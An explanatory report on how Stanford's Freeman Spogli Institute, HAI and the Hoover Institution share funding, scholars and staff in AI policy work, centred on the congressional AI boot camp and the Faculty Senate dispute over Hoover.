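# How Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, HAI and the Hoover Institution work together on AI policy

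## The three institutes and their work on AI

Three institutes at Stanford University advise the US government on artificial intelligence. The Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI) works on foreign affairs and security. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) works on the technology and its effects on people. The Hoover Institution is in effect a public policy think tank. The three share scholars, staff, events and research money. They also share a multi-day boot camp for congressional staff. It began in 2014 as a course on cybersecurity and has covered only AI since 2022.

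All three institutes are part of Stanford, but they differ considerably in who oversees and funds them. Hoover differs most from the other two, and the faculty have openly disputed its place at the university for decades.

### FSI

The Freeman Spogli Institute describes itself as Stanford's center for nonpartisan research, teaching and policy engagement on international issues. Colin Kahl, a political scientist, became its director on January 1, 2026, succeeding Michael McFaul, who had held the job since 2015. From 2021 to 2023, Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy, the third-highest civilian post at the Pentagon. David Studdert, Stanford's vice provost and dean of research, spoke for the university when FSI announced the appointment, which suggests that FSI's director answers to his office.

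Donors fund at least part of FSI's work. The Koum Family Foundation, for example, has endowed the institute's Israel Studies Program. That news appeared alongside *FSI scholars discuss world-changing tech in 2026*, Stanford University's notice of a panel on AI, biotechnology and geopolitical competition.

Two centers within FSI handle most of its work on AI. The Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) covers security, the older interest. Its Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance studies how AI and cybersecurity affect relations between states, and how the United States and its allies can keep their lead in AI. The CISAC staff page for Colin H. Kahl, who runs FSI, still lists him as the program's faculty director. CISAC also trains younger researchers, some of whom it has shared with HAI. The Cyber Policy Center, which FSI launched in 2019, focuses more on rules.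 Its scholars, who include lawyers, research digital technology, security and governance.

### HAI and its merger with Stanford Data Science

HAI is much younger than Hoover and has grown fast. Stanford computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, James Landay and Chris Manning founded it in 2019 with John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost. Li was already well known for ImageNet, a database of labeled images that helped set off the modern boom in machine learning. Landay recalled in Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI’s next era* (2026) that the founders wanted all seven of Stanford's schools involved because they expected AI to affect every part of society. The institute sits under the dean of research, according to Stanford HAI's job advertisement *Policy Research Manager*.

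Stanford HAI gets most of its income from gifts. In its annual report for 2024–25, it reported income of $36.2 million. Gifts and other income made up $30.3 million of that, endowment payouts $4.6 million and sponsored research $1.4 million. Its income has roughly doubled since 2019–20, when it reported $17.8 million, but the proportions have hardly changed. Gifts made up 84 percent of income that year.

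Companies are among HAI's funders. Its industry programs secured $22 million for research projects and collaborations in 2024–25, and it also runs training for executives. The accounts put gifts and "other income" on one line, so they do not show what share of the total came from business. That share would be useful to know because HAI teaches congressional staff how to think about regulating AI companies.

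HAI's policy and society team, led by Elena Cryst, turns Stanford faculty research into documents officials can use. In 2024–25 the team published nine policy briefs, two issue briefs and two white papers, and answered four federal requests for comment. More than 70 faculty members and scholars contributed. Stanford HAI's *Policy*, the team's web page, lists recent work including a November 2026 brief on how government agencies should evaluate AI tools in public services and an October response to the Food and Drug Administration on medical devices that use generative AI.

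HAI also placed eight students in congressional offices and think tanks in Washington in the summer of 2025. One of them drafted bills for Senator Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, and another helped the Senate Appropriations Committee look for ways to use AI in its work. HAI has also campaigned for a policy of its own, the National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers computing power and government data. Stanford's own researchers would clearly benefit, but so would those at universities with far less money.

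HAI initially spent little on policy. Its 2019–20 accounts show $153,212 for policy programs and the dissemination of research, about 2 percent of spending. The 2024–25 accounts don't list policy separately, so the growth in the policy team's output is easier to track than its cost.

In the same 2024–25 report, HAI's leaders announced that it would merge with Stanford Data Science, a university initiative with research centers in fields from astrophysics to neuroscience. They called the merger the most significant structural change since HAI's founding, though it has little to do with policy. The university released the details on May 4, 2026. According to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026), the combined institute keeps the HAI name, and Landay, who previously shared the title of director with Li and Etchemendy, now directs it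 alone. Emmanuel Candès, the mathematician who launched Stanford Data Science, becomes an associate director in charge of computing resources.

Li now has a smaller role at HAI, where she keeps the title of founding director and chairs the advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford. She also advises Stanford's current president, Jonathan Levin, on AI across the university. Hennessy said part of the council's job is to help find funding. Russell Wald remains executive director. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the booklet for that August's course, lists the new titles for Landay and Li and the existing one for Wald.

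Landay's reasons for the merger were mostly scientific. Problems in healthcare or cosmology require large, often sensitive datasets and the means to run AI on them. Stanford Data Science had a high-performance computing cluster, Marlowe. He wants research teams of 20 to 30 people that include professors, students, professional engineers and data scientists. HAI brought more than 400 affiliated scholars, its industry program and a record of $60 million in grants.

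By late 2026, the merger was well under way. The leadership had changed, HAI's website listed Marlowe in its research menu, and Stanford HAI had rewritten its mission, which is now to advance humanity "through AI and data science." In November, the policy page still showed the same kinds of work as before, on healthcare, geopolitics, the governance of large AI models and the research resource. The merger had not yet visibly changed HAI's advice to Washington.

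### Hoover's separate standing

Herbert Hoover, a Stanford graduate and later US president, founded the Hoover Institution in 1919. Its mission statement commits it to limited government, private enterprise, peace and the American way. FSI and HAI have no comparable creed. Condoleezza Rice became the institution's director in 2020 and still held the post in August 2026. She is a political scientist who was Stanford's provost in the 1990s and then national security advisor and secretary of state under President George W. Bush.

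Stanford University's *Stanford’s relationship to the Hoover Institution highlights Faculty Senate discussion* (2021) records how Rice explained Hoover's finances and governance to the university's professors in January 2021. Hoover has its own Board of Overseers, which automatically includes the university's president and the chair of its trustees, but Hoover's director reports to Stanford's president. Less than 2 percent of Hoover's operating budget comes from Stanford, mostly to support its buildings. The rest comes from gifts by individuals and foundations and from endowment income.

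Stanford has formal authority over Hoover's director but very little control over the institution's budget. Hoover does its own fundraising and offers donors access to its scholars. *Building an Informed Policy Community*, part of Hoover's report on 2024–25, describes 46 regional events and a private webinar series in which fellows discuss policy with major donors. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke to Rice about semiconductors and generative AI at an overseers' meeting in October 2024.

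However, Hoover shares many of its senior fellows with Stanford's academic departments. Rice told the professors that 66 percent held tenure there. Other fellows come for a fixed term to work on a project, and visiting fellows have often just left government.

Hoover's unit for AI is the Technology Policy Accelerator, a program on emerging technologies and their geopolitical effects. Together with HAI, it sponsors a group of Stanford scholars who research AI and geopolitics. Hoover and Stanford's School of Engineering also jointly lead the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review*, a yearly primer for policymakers on new technologies. Hoover released the second edition in Washington, with briefings for policymakers and diplomats.

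### The Faculty Senate debate

Hoover's conservative reputation has long caused trouble at Stanford. In 1983 the Faculty Senate, which represents professors, asked the university to reassess its relationship with Hoover after dozens of Hoover fellows had joined the Reagan administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pandemic falsehoods lead Stanford to examine ties to right-wing Hoover Institution* (2020). The worry was that fellows were lending Stanford's name to partisan views. Rice counted about 14 faculty resolutions and at least six committees on Hoover over the years.

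The argument resumed during the pandemic, when Scott Atlas, a radiologist and Hoover senior fellow, was advising President Trump on COVID-19. Many of Stanford's medical faculty thought his advice was dangerous. In September 2020, more than 100 professors signed a petition asking whether Hoover's mission statement gave it a predetermined point of view. In November, the faculty senate voted to condemn Atlas's actions. On February 11, 2021, four professors proposed that the senate set up a committee to conduct a "thorough and comprehensive review" of Hoover's relationship with Stanford.

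The first of their two arguments was about the conduct of Hoover fellows. David Spiegel, a psychiatrist, said that fellows writing about COVID-19 outside their expertise had damaged the university's reputation. The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate votes to put University Provost, Hoover Director in charge* (2021) gives the example of Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who predicted in March 2020 that at most about 5,000 Americans would die. By the time of the debate, the toll was close to 500,000. David Palumbo-Liu, a professor of comparative literature, granted that many fellows did valuable research and teaching, but said partisanship had led some away from fact and good-faith argument.

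The four also argued that a university should not endorse a political program, and that Hoover's mission statement amounts to one. They contrasted Hoover with FSI, whose website said it "explicitly separates itself from ideological commitments."

Rice did not deny that Hoover "has a view." She called it a set of values that belonged to neither party, and compared it with the commitment to gender equity at Stanford's Clayman Institute. She said the values do not determine what fellows conclude, and that Hoover fellows give money equally to both parties while the university as a whole leans Democratic. The donation figure is a fairly good answer to the charge of party loyalty, but not to the point about the mission statement, because people who vote differently can still work for an institution with a fixed position on the size of government.

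Persis Drell, then the provost, objected to the proposed committee. She said the rules governing Hoover were already written down, and she suspected that the real aim was to denounce scholars for unpopular opinions. She received many demands to censure Stanford faculty, not all of them about Hoover, and argued that acting only on those aimed at one side of politics would violate academic freedom. Other senators found the committee's task unclear or feared that it would set Hoover and the rest of Stanford against each other. Stanford University's *Faculty Senate seeks future report on increased collaboration* (2021) reports that President Marc Tessier-Lavigne sided with Drell, which leaves little doubt that the university's leadership opposed the proposal.

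Etchemendy, one of HAI's founders, moved to drop the committee and instead have Drell, the provost, and Rice, Hoover's director, report on how they were "increasing interaction" between Hoover and the university. Three-quarters of the senators backed the final resolution. The critics had asked for an independent inquiry, which Drell had opposed. Spiegel said he was troubled by what sounded to him like a request to be left alone.

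Drell and Rice reported back in February 2022. Senators and Hoover fellows had met for three dinners, attended by about 70 people, and agreed that campus debate was less civil than it should be. Stanford University's *Faculty Senate details increased interaction with Hoover Institution, grading changes* (2022) reports that Rice also told the senate that nearly two-thirds of Hoover's senior fellows held joint appointments elsewhere in the university, and that she wanted more of them. She planned a fellowship for scholars in science, technology and engineering whose work bears on policy. Hoover's work on AI has gone in that direction, but little of that was due to the senate, since Rice had already named China and technology among Hoover's research priorities in January 2021.

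In 2023 the Faculty Senate considered a resolution aimed at two of Hoover's overseers, the media owner Rupert Murdoch and the political donor Rebekah Mercer. Tessier-Lavigne (2023) opposed it in *President's prepared remarks to Faculty Senate against resolution directed at Hoover Overseers*, arguing that a university must support a diversity of views. In October 2025, after years of argument about the Atlas vote, senators approved a motion on the senate's authority to issue such rebukes (Stanford University, 2025).

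### Offices in Washington

Hoover is the only one of the three with a documented office in Washington, DC. According to the Hoover Institution's *Hoover in DC*, visiting fellows work and hold conferences at the New York Avenue branch, and a permanent staff brings their research to the attention of government, the media and other think tanks.

In late 2024 Hoover bought a larger Washington home, a century-old building four blocks north of the White House that it expects to open in 2027 after renovation. The building cost $9 million and has nearly 10,000 square feet, according to *Stanford University Coming To Downtown D.C*, a report by the property publication Bisnow. The plans provide for about 10 employees, a conference room, offices for visitors and regular events. The legal buyer was Stanford University, which said in its application to the city's zoning board that the investment reflected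 "Stanford’s expanded commitment" to policy at the national level. The application assigns the building to Hoover, and the plans Bisnow describes set aside no space for HAI or FSI.

Stanford owns another building in Washington, in the Woodley Park neighborhood, but uses it to house and teach undergraduates. HAI works in the city through visits. Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) lists policy briefings there, and the summer fellows work from their hosts' offices. HAI brings congressional staff to California for longer conversations.

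## The boot camp for congressional staff, 2014 to 2026

HAI's AI course for congressional staff grew out of a cybersecurity course at Hoover. Amy Zegart and Herbert Lin, who both had ties to Hoover and CISAC, organized the first cybersecurity course in August 2014 for two dozen senior House and Senate staffers. Hoover and CISAC co-sponsored it (Hoover Institution, 2014).

### From cybersecurity to AI

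The 2014 course lasted three days. According to CISAC's *Inaugural cyber boot camp brings congressional staffers to Silicon Valley*, the staffers came from committees including Intelligence, Judiciary and Appropriations, and from offices including those of Nancy Pelosi and John McCain. They heard a privacy lawyer and a Brookings scholar argue about security and civil liberties, played White House and Pentagon staff in a mock cyber crisis, and met security chiefs at Google. Zegart hoped the contacts they made would grow into a council of officials, scholars and companies that met regularly.

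In 2015, FSI joined CISAC and Hoover as a host, and the Stanford Cyber Initiative became a co-sponsor. By 2017 the boot camp had five sponsors, including a congressional fellowship program. FSI's *Exploring cybersecurity, Capitol Hill-style* counts the 2017 course as the third, so Stanford apparently held no boot camp for congressional staff in 2016, when Hoover held one for the media.

AI entered the title in 2019, with the "Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Boot Camp." Hoover remained a sponsor, FSI's new Cyber Policy Center replaced CISAC, and HAI, founded that year, joined them. Lin ran the course with Andrew Grotto of the Cyber Policy Center. Much of it was still about cybersecurity. On the first day, staffers had to decide whether a fictional hospital should pay hackers to unlock its data. One told the organizers that "as a policy person" the answer was a firm no, but that the hospital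 role required a yes (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford*, 2019). AI came up in sessions with Fei-Fei Li and the computer scientist Emma Brunskill, and at a dinner for 150 guests, where John Etchemendy warned that it could deepen inequality.

HAI ran the next course under its own name in August 2022, with AI as the only subject. The change of subject probably explains much of the change of sponsor, since HAI had the computer scientists. It must also have mattered that Russell Wald, who had helped start the 2014 course while at Hoover, now worked for HAI.

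Because of this history, sources disagree about which boot camp was the first, and HAI itself has used three different dates. In its 2022 booklet, Stanford HAI thanked Zegart, Lin and Wald for founding Stanford's first congressional boot camp in 2014, and captioned a photo of the 2019 class as Hoover's. Stanford HAI (2023) said it had launched the program in 2019. The current program page, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026), describes the course as in its fifth year, which puts the start in 2022. Staffers' travel disclosures also called the 2022 course "inaugural." All three dates are defensible because Stanford began teaching congressional staff about technology in 2014, HAI joined in 2019, and the course has been HAI's own since 2022.

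### What FSI and Hoover still supply

FSI and Hoover kept teaching at the boot camp after HAI took it over. In 2022, Francis Fukuyama of FSI and Condoleezza Rice of Hoover spoke about disinformation and digital authoritarianism at the main dinner. Zegart, Harold Trinkunas of CISAC and Brad Boyd, a specialist in military AI, led a session on intelligence and international security.

The closest cooperation in recent years was a simulation in August 2024. For three hours, staffers acted as the National Security Council during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait and had to deal with the possible use of AI for national security. Each institute supplied one of the three people who ran it: Jacob Ganz of Hoover's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative, Drew Spence of HAI, and Trinkunas, who was CISAC's deputy director. The agenda, which HAI filed with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel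 Disclosure Form* (2024), lists that Tuesday's industry panel, reception and dinner at Hoover.

The simulation seems to have ended there. HAI still promised one in its description of the 2025 course, but the hourly agenda had no slot for it, so HAI probably reused the previous year's text. The 2026 agenda has no simulation either, and no gap long enough for one.

The 2026 agenda lists 20 sessions, visits and dinner talks, not counting the welcome, meals and debriefings. Only two have a speaker with an FSI or Hoover title. Colin Kahl, FSI's director, and Zegart, a senior fellow at both FSI and Hoover, taught a 90-minute session on national security with the computer scientist Yejin Choi. Rice spoke at the Tuesday dinner. Three more of the 20 have speakers whose biographies mention a second post at FSI or Hoover, such as the law professor Nathaniel Persily and the robotics researcher Allison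 Okamura.

By the same count of titles, FSI or Hoover speakers appeared in five of 18 items in 2024 and two of 21 in 2025. They no longer had the simulation, and HAI stopped inviting FSI-affiliated speakers for sessions on deepfakes and climate. In 2025 it added sessions on AI agents, robotics and scientific discovery, and a trip to the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory. The dinner also moved out of Hoover. FSI and Hoover now mainly supply the security session and a famous speaker, a much smaller part than in 2019.

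### Attendance and cost

Stanford HAI invites mid- to senior-level staff to apply and pays for their flights, hotel, local transport and meals. Wald's reason for bringing them to California is that in Washington "life is going to intervene," as he told VentureBeat for *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*.

Applications to the boot camp rose 40 percent in 2023, and hundreds of people applied for 28 places, according to a Washington Post report by Nitasha Tiku quoted in the newsletter *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023). Few congressional offices have an AI specialist. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is…*, reported in October that no House member appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI, though Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire a fellow to do so.

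The table gives the known figures. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, took its counts from travel disclosures.

| Year | Sponsors | Staffers, by Stanford's figures | Staffers, by LegiStorm's count | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Hoover, CISAC | two dozen | – | both parties |
| 2015 | Hoover, CISAC, FSI, Stanford Cyber Initiative | 30 expected | – | – |
| 2017 | the same four and the Stuart Family Congressional Fellowship Program | almost three dozen | – | – |
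| 2019 | Hoover, Cyber Policy Center, HAI | 24 | – | both parties |
| 2022 | HAI | 25 | 24 | 13 Democrats, 11 Republicans |
| 2023 | HAI | 28 | 32 | 15 Democrats, 16 Republicans |
| 2024 | HAI | 16 from the House | 27 | 13 Democrats, 13 Republicans |
| 2025 | HAI | no total | – | – |
| 2026 | HAI | 24 listed | – | 11 Democrats, 10 Republicans, 3 committee staff with no party given |

LegiStorm's figure for 2022 is probably right. Stanford News' *AI boot camp for policymakers* counted 25 staffers, but HAI's running total after the 2023 course was 76, which requires 24 in 2019, 24 in 2022 and 28 in 2023. The gap of four in 2023 is harder to explain. LegiStorm may have used a list that included people who later dropped out. HAI's first list for 2024 had 18 House staffers and its final one had 16, so this could easily happen.

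Each year's group is split almost evenly between the parties, and the staff often come from important offices. In 2024, senior advisers to Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, attended. The 2026 list includes aides to Senators Ted Cruz, Josh Hawley, Adam Schiff and Maria Cantwell. Ten of that year's 24 participants came from the Senate. One of them, Clint Trocchio, chief clerk of the Senate Appropriations Committee, had recently completed a Hoover fellowship for veterans and used it to develop a plan for the committee's policy lab.

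The course is cheap for an institute of HAI's size. Before the 2024 trip, HAI estimated that each House staffer would cost $2,194: $1,000 for airfare, $735 for three hotel nights, $259 for meals and $200 for ground transportation. Nick Adams, legislative director to Representative Laurel Lee of Florida, cost $1,617.89, mostly because his airfare was only $515.99. At that rate, travel for all 27 people on LegiStorm's list would have cost about $44,000. The 2022 trips cost $51,349, or about $2,140 each, according to LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA*. These figures exclude Stanford's spending on staff time and events.

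### Companies in the classroom

One objection to the boot camp is that it gives companies access to the people who write the laws on their products. Company speakers have taken part since 2014, when Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, gave a keynote and executives from Microsoft, Visa and Palantir sat on a panel. Some speakers made requests. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's chief security officer, for example, asked the staffers to think, once they were back in Washington, about how government agencies work with companies. The 2015 course was scheduled to end at Facebook's headquarters, and the 2017 course included a trip to a Tesla factory.

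The AI companies are at least as prominent now. In 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke at the keynote dinner with Rice and Li. Earlier that day, policy heads from Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz joined a panel on the role of business, according to the agenda filed with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025). Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz was back on the 2026 program, along with Andy Song of Google DeepMind and Sarah Guo, an investor in AI companies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the dinner speaker that year, again with Rice and Li. The business panels come just before a reception, which HAI's 2024 agenda described as a chance to ask the panelists more specific questions.

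Several of the 2026 speakers whom HAI lists as Stanford faculty also have posts in industry. John Hennessy chairs the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Li runs the AI company World Labs. H.-S. Philip Wong, who taught the session on chips, is a consulting chief scientist for the chipmaker TSMC.

The companies also had an interest in legislation that some of the staffers were working on. Will Burns, an aide to Representative Jay Obernolte, was working on bills for a national AI framework that would override state laws. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) lists Google and Nvidia among the companies lobbying Congress for such a framework. The article is about a different trip, on which a tech industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from those companies and others. Meeting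 companies was the whole purpose of that trip, while at Stanford companies had two of the 20 program items and shared one of those with Rice and Li.

HAI answers the objection by pointing to its funding. Wald said in 2023 that his division took no corporate funding, and the main funder of that year's course was the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that supports work on AI. Both statements come from Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, an automated summary of a news report, apparently Tiku's in the Washington Post. Stanford told the House that it was the sole sponsor of the trip for the 2025 course. This does not necessarily conflict with the foundation's support in 2023, because sponsors have to declare outside money meant for the trip itself, but probably not a general gift to HAI.

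If Wald's account is right, companies don't pay for the course. They have little need to, because HAI invites them to speak without charging them. House rules make that invitation valuable. A sponsor that employs federal lobbyists may take House staff only to a one-day event, while a university can host them for longer and need not promise that lobbyists will stay away. Google and Nvidia lobby Congress, so neither could fly House staffers out for a three-day course of its own, but both could speak to them at Stanford's.

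The separation inside HAI also looks thinner than it did in 2023. Wald led only the policy division then, but he is now executive director of the whole institute, which raises money from companies. Vanessa Parli, who moderated the 2026 business panel, manages HAI's industry research partnerships as well as its policy engagement. There is no evidence that a company has used such a tie to shape the agenda. The case for letting staffers question the firms they may regulate is still good, but it would be stronger if the panel included a critic of those firms. In 2026 all three of its speakers were from Google DeepMind or venture capital. Critics did appear elsewhere on the program. Deborah Raji, who works on holding AI developers accountable, spoke about governance the day before.

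### Has it changed any laws?

The boldest claim for the boot camp came in 2015 from Brett DeWitt, staff director of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, who had attended the year before. He said the course had "directly supported" Congress in passing five cybersecurity bills in December 2014. CISAC quoted him in *Congressional Staffers Headed to Stanford for Cybersecurity Training* to promote the next course.

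DeWitt was in a position to know, but the timing makes a large effect unlikely. The course ended on August 20, less than four months before the bills passed, and at least one of them, the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, had been before the Senate since July 2013. The course may well have helped staffers finish work on existing bills, but DeWitt did not name a provision that came from it.

In 2017, Zegart made the more modest claim that a lawyer on McCain's staff had attended an earlier boot camp and that McCain, who then chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, later consulted CISAC and Hoover on cybersecurity. Lin said that former participants routinely called him for advice on policy or legislation. He also credited the boot camp with his seat on President Obama's cybersecurity commission, which issued its recommendations in December 2016. Most of these conversations were confidential,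 and neither scholar named a bill. Still, their accounts are decent evidence that the boot camp gave Stanford's security experts access to policymakers in Washington.

The evidence for the AI course is thinner. In 2023, HAI reported, without giving names, that one member of the 2019 class had joined President Biden's cabinet and that others held senior posts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office. But the course selects fairly senior staff, some of whom would have risen anyway. HAI also quoted a House Judiciary Committee lawyer who had left with "a more nuanced understanding" of AI. Many other participants probably did too, but that doesn't show that the course changed any bill they wrote.

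Staffers also learn about AI from other universities. Johns Hopkins gathered about 50 staffers in Washington to discuss AI in July 2024, and Princeton had held sessions that May and June, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). Even if a bill closely matched what Stanford taught, its ideas could have come from elsewhere. HAI could better measure the boot camp's influence by comparing the later work of the staffers it accepted with that of similar applicants it turned away.

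## People with posts in more than one institute

Amy Zegart, who helped found the congressional boot camp, is a senior fellow at all three institutes and an associate director of HAI. Several other scholars have posts at two of them. Most of these are individual appointments, but HAI and CISAC ran a joint fellowship for several years from 2019.

### Amy Zegart's three fellowships

Zegart's main management duties are at Hoover, where she runs the Technology Policy Accelerator and a national security fellowship program, according to the accelerator's staff page, *Technology Policy Accelerator*. She also teaches about 100 Stanford students a year how new technologies are changing espionage.

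Zegart's main job at FSI has ended. She co-directed CISAC from 2013 to 2018 and founded the Stanford Cyber Policy Program, according to Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Amy Zegart*. Stanford FSI's *Amy Zegart* still lists her as a senior fellow with a CISAC address, but her recent biographies don't mention any FSI program that she runs now.

Stanford HAI cited Zegart's career at FSI and Hoover as a qualification when it made her an associate director. HAI's other associate directors include an economist, a bioengineer and a political theorist, so she presumably covers national security. She had already chaired a Stanford committee on AI and international security, according to an older biography, Stanford HAI's *Amy Zegart*. HAI now offers joint grants with Hoover's accelerator for research on AI and geopolitics (Hoover Institution), so she has a senior role at both funders.

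Zegart's writing is harder to assign to one institute than the accelerator, which is clearly Hoover's. Her best-known work on the subject, *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022), is about American intelligence and the technology that is changing it. Princeton University Press published the book, and both Hoover and HAI list it in their biographies of her.

### Who else has two posts

The table shows the posts of Zegart and six others. All the listings date from 2026 except Marietje Schaake's FSI listing, which is on an archived site.

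| Person | FSI | HAI | Hoover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy Zegart | senior fellow | senior fellow, associate director | senior fellow |
| Herbert Lin | senior research scholar, CISAC | on the faculty page, with no HAI title | research fellow |
| Condoleezza Rice | – | advisory council member | director |
| Nathaniel Persily | appointment alongside the law school | faculty affiliate | – |
| Marietje Schaake | fellow, Cyber Policy Center | international policy fellow | – |
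| Russ Altman | – | senior fellow, associate director | senior fellow by courtesy, science fellow |
| Drew Endy | senior fellow by courtesy | – | senior fellow by courtesy, science fellow |

Lin's two posts both deal with the security side of technology. He works on cyber policy at CISAC and Hoover, and directs the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review*, according to Boston Global Forum's *Herbert Lin* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Herbert Lin* lists only his CISAC and Hoover titles, so someone who appears on HAI's website does not necessarily work there.

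Rice joined HAI's advisory council before most of the cooperation on AI between HAI and Hoover began. Stanford HAI's *HAI 2020 Annual Report* (2021) already lists her as a member, along with technology executives such as Eric Schmidt and Marissa Mayer. The seat lets Hoover's director advise HAI but gives her no authority there.

Persily used to have a bigger role at FSI. In 2023 he co-directed the Cyber Policy Center, then a joint initiative of FSI and the law school (Stanford Law School's *Jeff Hancock Named Co-Director of the Cyber Policy Center* (2023)). His biography in the 2026 boot camp booklet lists an FSI appointment but not the directorship. He now co-directs the law school's own AI initiative.

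Schaake, a Dutch politician, sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019, then came to Stanford as the Cyber Policy Center's international policy director and an HAI fellow. Her HAI post is current, but her post at the center, which is part of FSI, is less certain because Stanford HAI's *Marietje Schaake* still used the center's old name in March 2026. The center was renamed the Tech Impact and Policy Center in September 2025 (Stanford Cyber Policy Center). At HAI, she and the political theorist Rob Reich lead the program that sends students to work in Washington for the summer. HAI's partner in the program is Stanford's ethics center, according to Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy*, although FSI and Hoover have more contacts in government.

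Some of these scholars also have ties to companies. Zegart is on the board of Kratos, a defense contractor, and Rice is on the board of C3.ai, which sells AI software. Stanford HAI disclosed both positions in the booklet it gave to congressional staff in 2026. Disclosing them is good practice because both women teach those staffers about AI and security or American competitiveness.

### The fellowship that HAI and CISAC shared

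The HAI-CISAC fellowship was a formal program for researchers who were finishing or had just finished a doctorate or similar degree, according to USC Viterbi's notice for applicants, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) Policy Fellowship* (2018). Fellows had to study a policy question related to HAI's mission and contribute to CISAC's work on digital security. They attended seminars at both institutes and a CISAC workshop, held every two weeks, on working with policymakers. They had to produce something useful for policy, such as an article or a briefing for officials.

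Shazeeda Ahmed and Colin Garvey were among the first fellows, in 2019–20. Julie George of Cornell and Ian Reynolds of American University joined in 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2022). George studied why some technologies with both civilian and military uses spread between countries, and Reynolds studied the history of AI in US military command. HAI also shared a fellow that year, Eddie Yang, with FSI's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. Yang was studying how the habits of a repressive state limit what it can do with AI.

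It isn't clear who paid for CISAC's fellows. HAI spent $942,590 on postdocs and fellows in 2019–20 and another $225,624 on support for partner centers at Stanford, but its accounts do not show how much of either amount went to the CISAC fellows.

The fellowship that CISAC shared with HAI has probably ended. CISAC offered an HAI policy fellowship in its call for 2023–24 but not in its call for 2025–26. The call for 2027–28 lists three AI fellowships, none with HAI in its name (CISAC). HAI may still pay for individual researchers at CISAC, but the sharing between them now seems to depend mainly on personal appointments.

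Hoover is now CISAC's closer partner for AI fellowships. In May 2026 CISAC advertised a one-year postdoctoral fellowship on AI and military competition. The fellow would help build a dataset on the use of AI in nuclear command and control, which researchers would use to write scenarios for nuclear wargames. The project would also gather the views of AI and nuclear experts on when AI might weaken or strengthen deterrence. Colin Kahl, FSI's director, supervises the fellowship with three colleagues who have posts at Hoover: the arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, Lin, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming initiative. CISAC formally runs the fellowship alone, but much of the expertise comes from people it shares with Hoover.

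### Staff who changed institutes

HAI hired several of its policy staff from FSI and Hoover. Russell Wald, its executive director, previously managed national security and government affairs at Hoover. Elena Cryst, who leads HAI's policy team, held director roles at FSI, including at CISAC and the Cyber Policy Center. Tracy Navichoque, who manages HAI's program on AI and society, came from the Cyber Policy Center's Global Digital Policy Incubator, where she provided human rights defenders with analysis of technology governance.

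These moves may matter more than some of the double appointments. A faculty affiliate can have little to do with an institute from year to year, while Wald and Cryst run HAI's dealings with Washington every day. They already knew the scholars at their old institutes when they joined HAI, which must make it easier to find a speaker or an author there.

Others have moved between FSI and Hoover. Max Lamparth, who works on making language models safer and easier to interpret, was a postdoctoral fellow at CISAC and other Stanford centers before becoming a research fellow at Hoover's accelerator. Brad Boyd, the specialist in military AI who moderated the boot camp's security session in 2026, has been a senior military fellow at CISAC and a visiting fellow at Hoover. He is now at Stanford's Gordian Knot Center, which works on national security innovation.

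### The end of the Stanford Internet Observatory

Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer who studies encryption and online safety, moved from FSI to HAI in July 2024, as her old employer, the Stanford Internet Observatory, was losing most of its staff. The Observatory, a research group at the Cyber Policy Center, had studied the abuse of social media since 2019, including child exploitation and false claims about vaccines. It also ran a project with the University of Washington that tracked misleading information about the 2020 and 2022 elections.

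Because of the election project, Republicans in Congress accused the Observatory of helping the government censor conservatives, which its researchers denied. Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed documents from Stanford, and conservative groups sued the Observatory and its researchers three times, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. Jordan's committee included students in its requests and published their names. Stanford spent millions of dollars on the legal defense.

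Alex Stamos, the founding director, left in November 2023. In June 2024, Stanford did not renew the contract of Renée DiResta, the research manager. Platformer reported that the university had told others on the eight-person team to look for jobs elsewhere. Jordan celebrated with the words "Free speech wins again!" (Michigan Public, *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks*, 2024).

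Stanford disputed that account in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Update on the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO)*, writing that it "has not shut down or dismantled SIO as a result of outside pressure." It acknowledged a funding problem, because the founding grants would soon run out. Jeff Hancock, a communication professor and already the Observatory's faculty director, would lead it. Its journal, annual conference and child safety work would continue, along with some research on misinformation around the 2024 election.

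Critics thought politics was the real cause. Platformer concluded that Stanford had decided the lab was "more trouble than it is worth." In *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the outcome a partisan victory. Stamos and DiResta were kinder to the university. They thanked it for defending their work as far as the Supreme Court and asked it to support the rest of the team.

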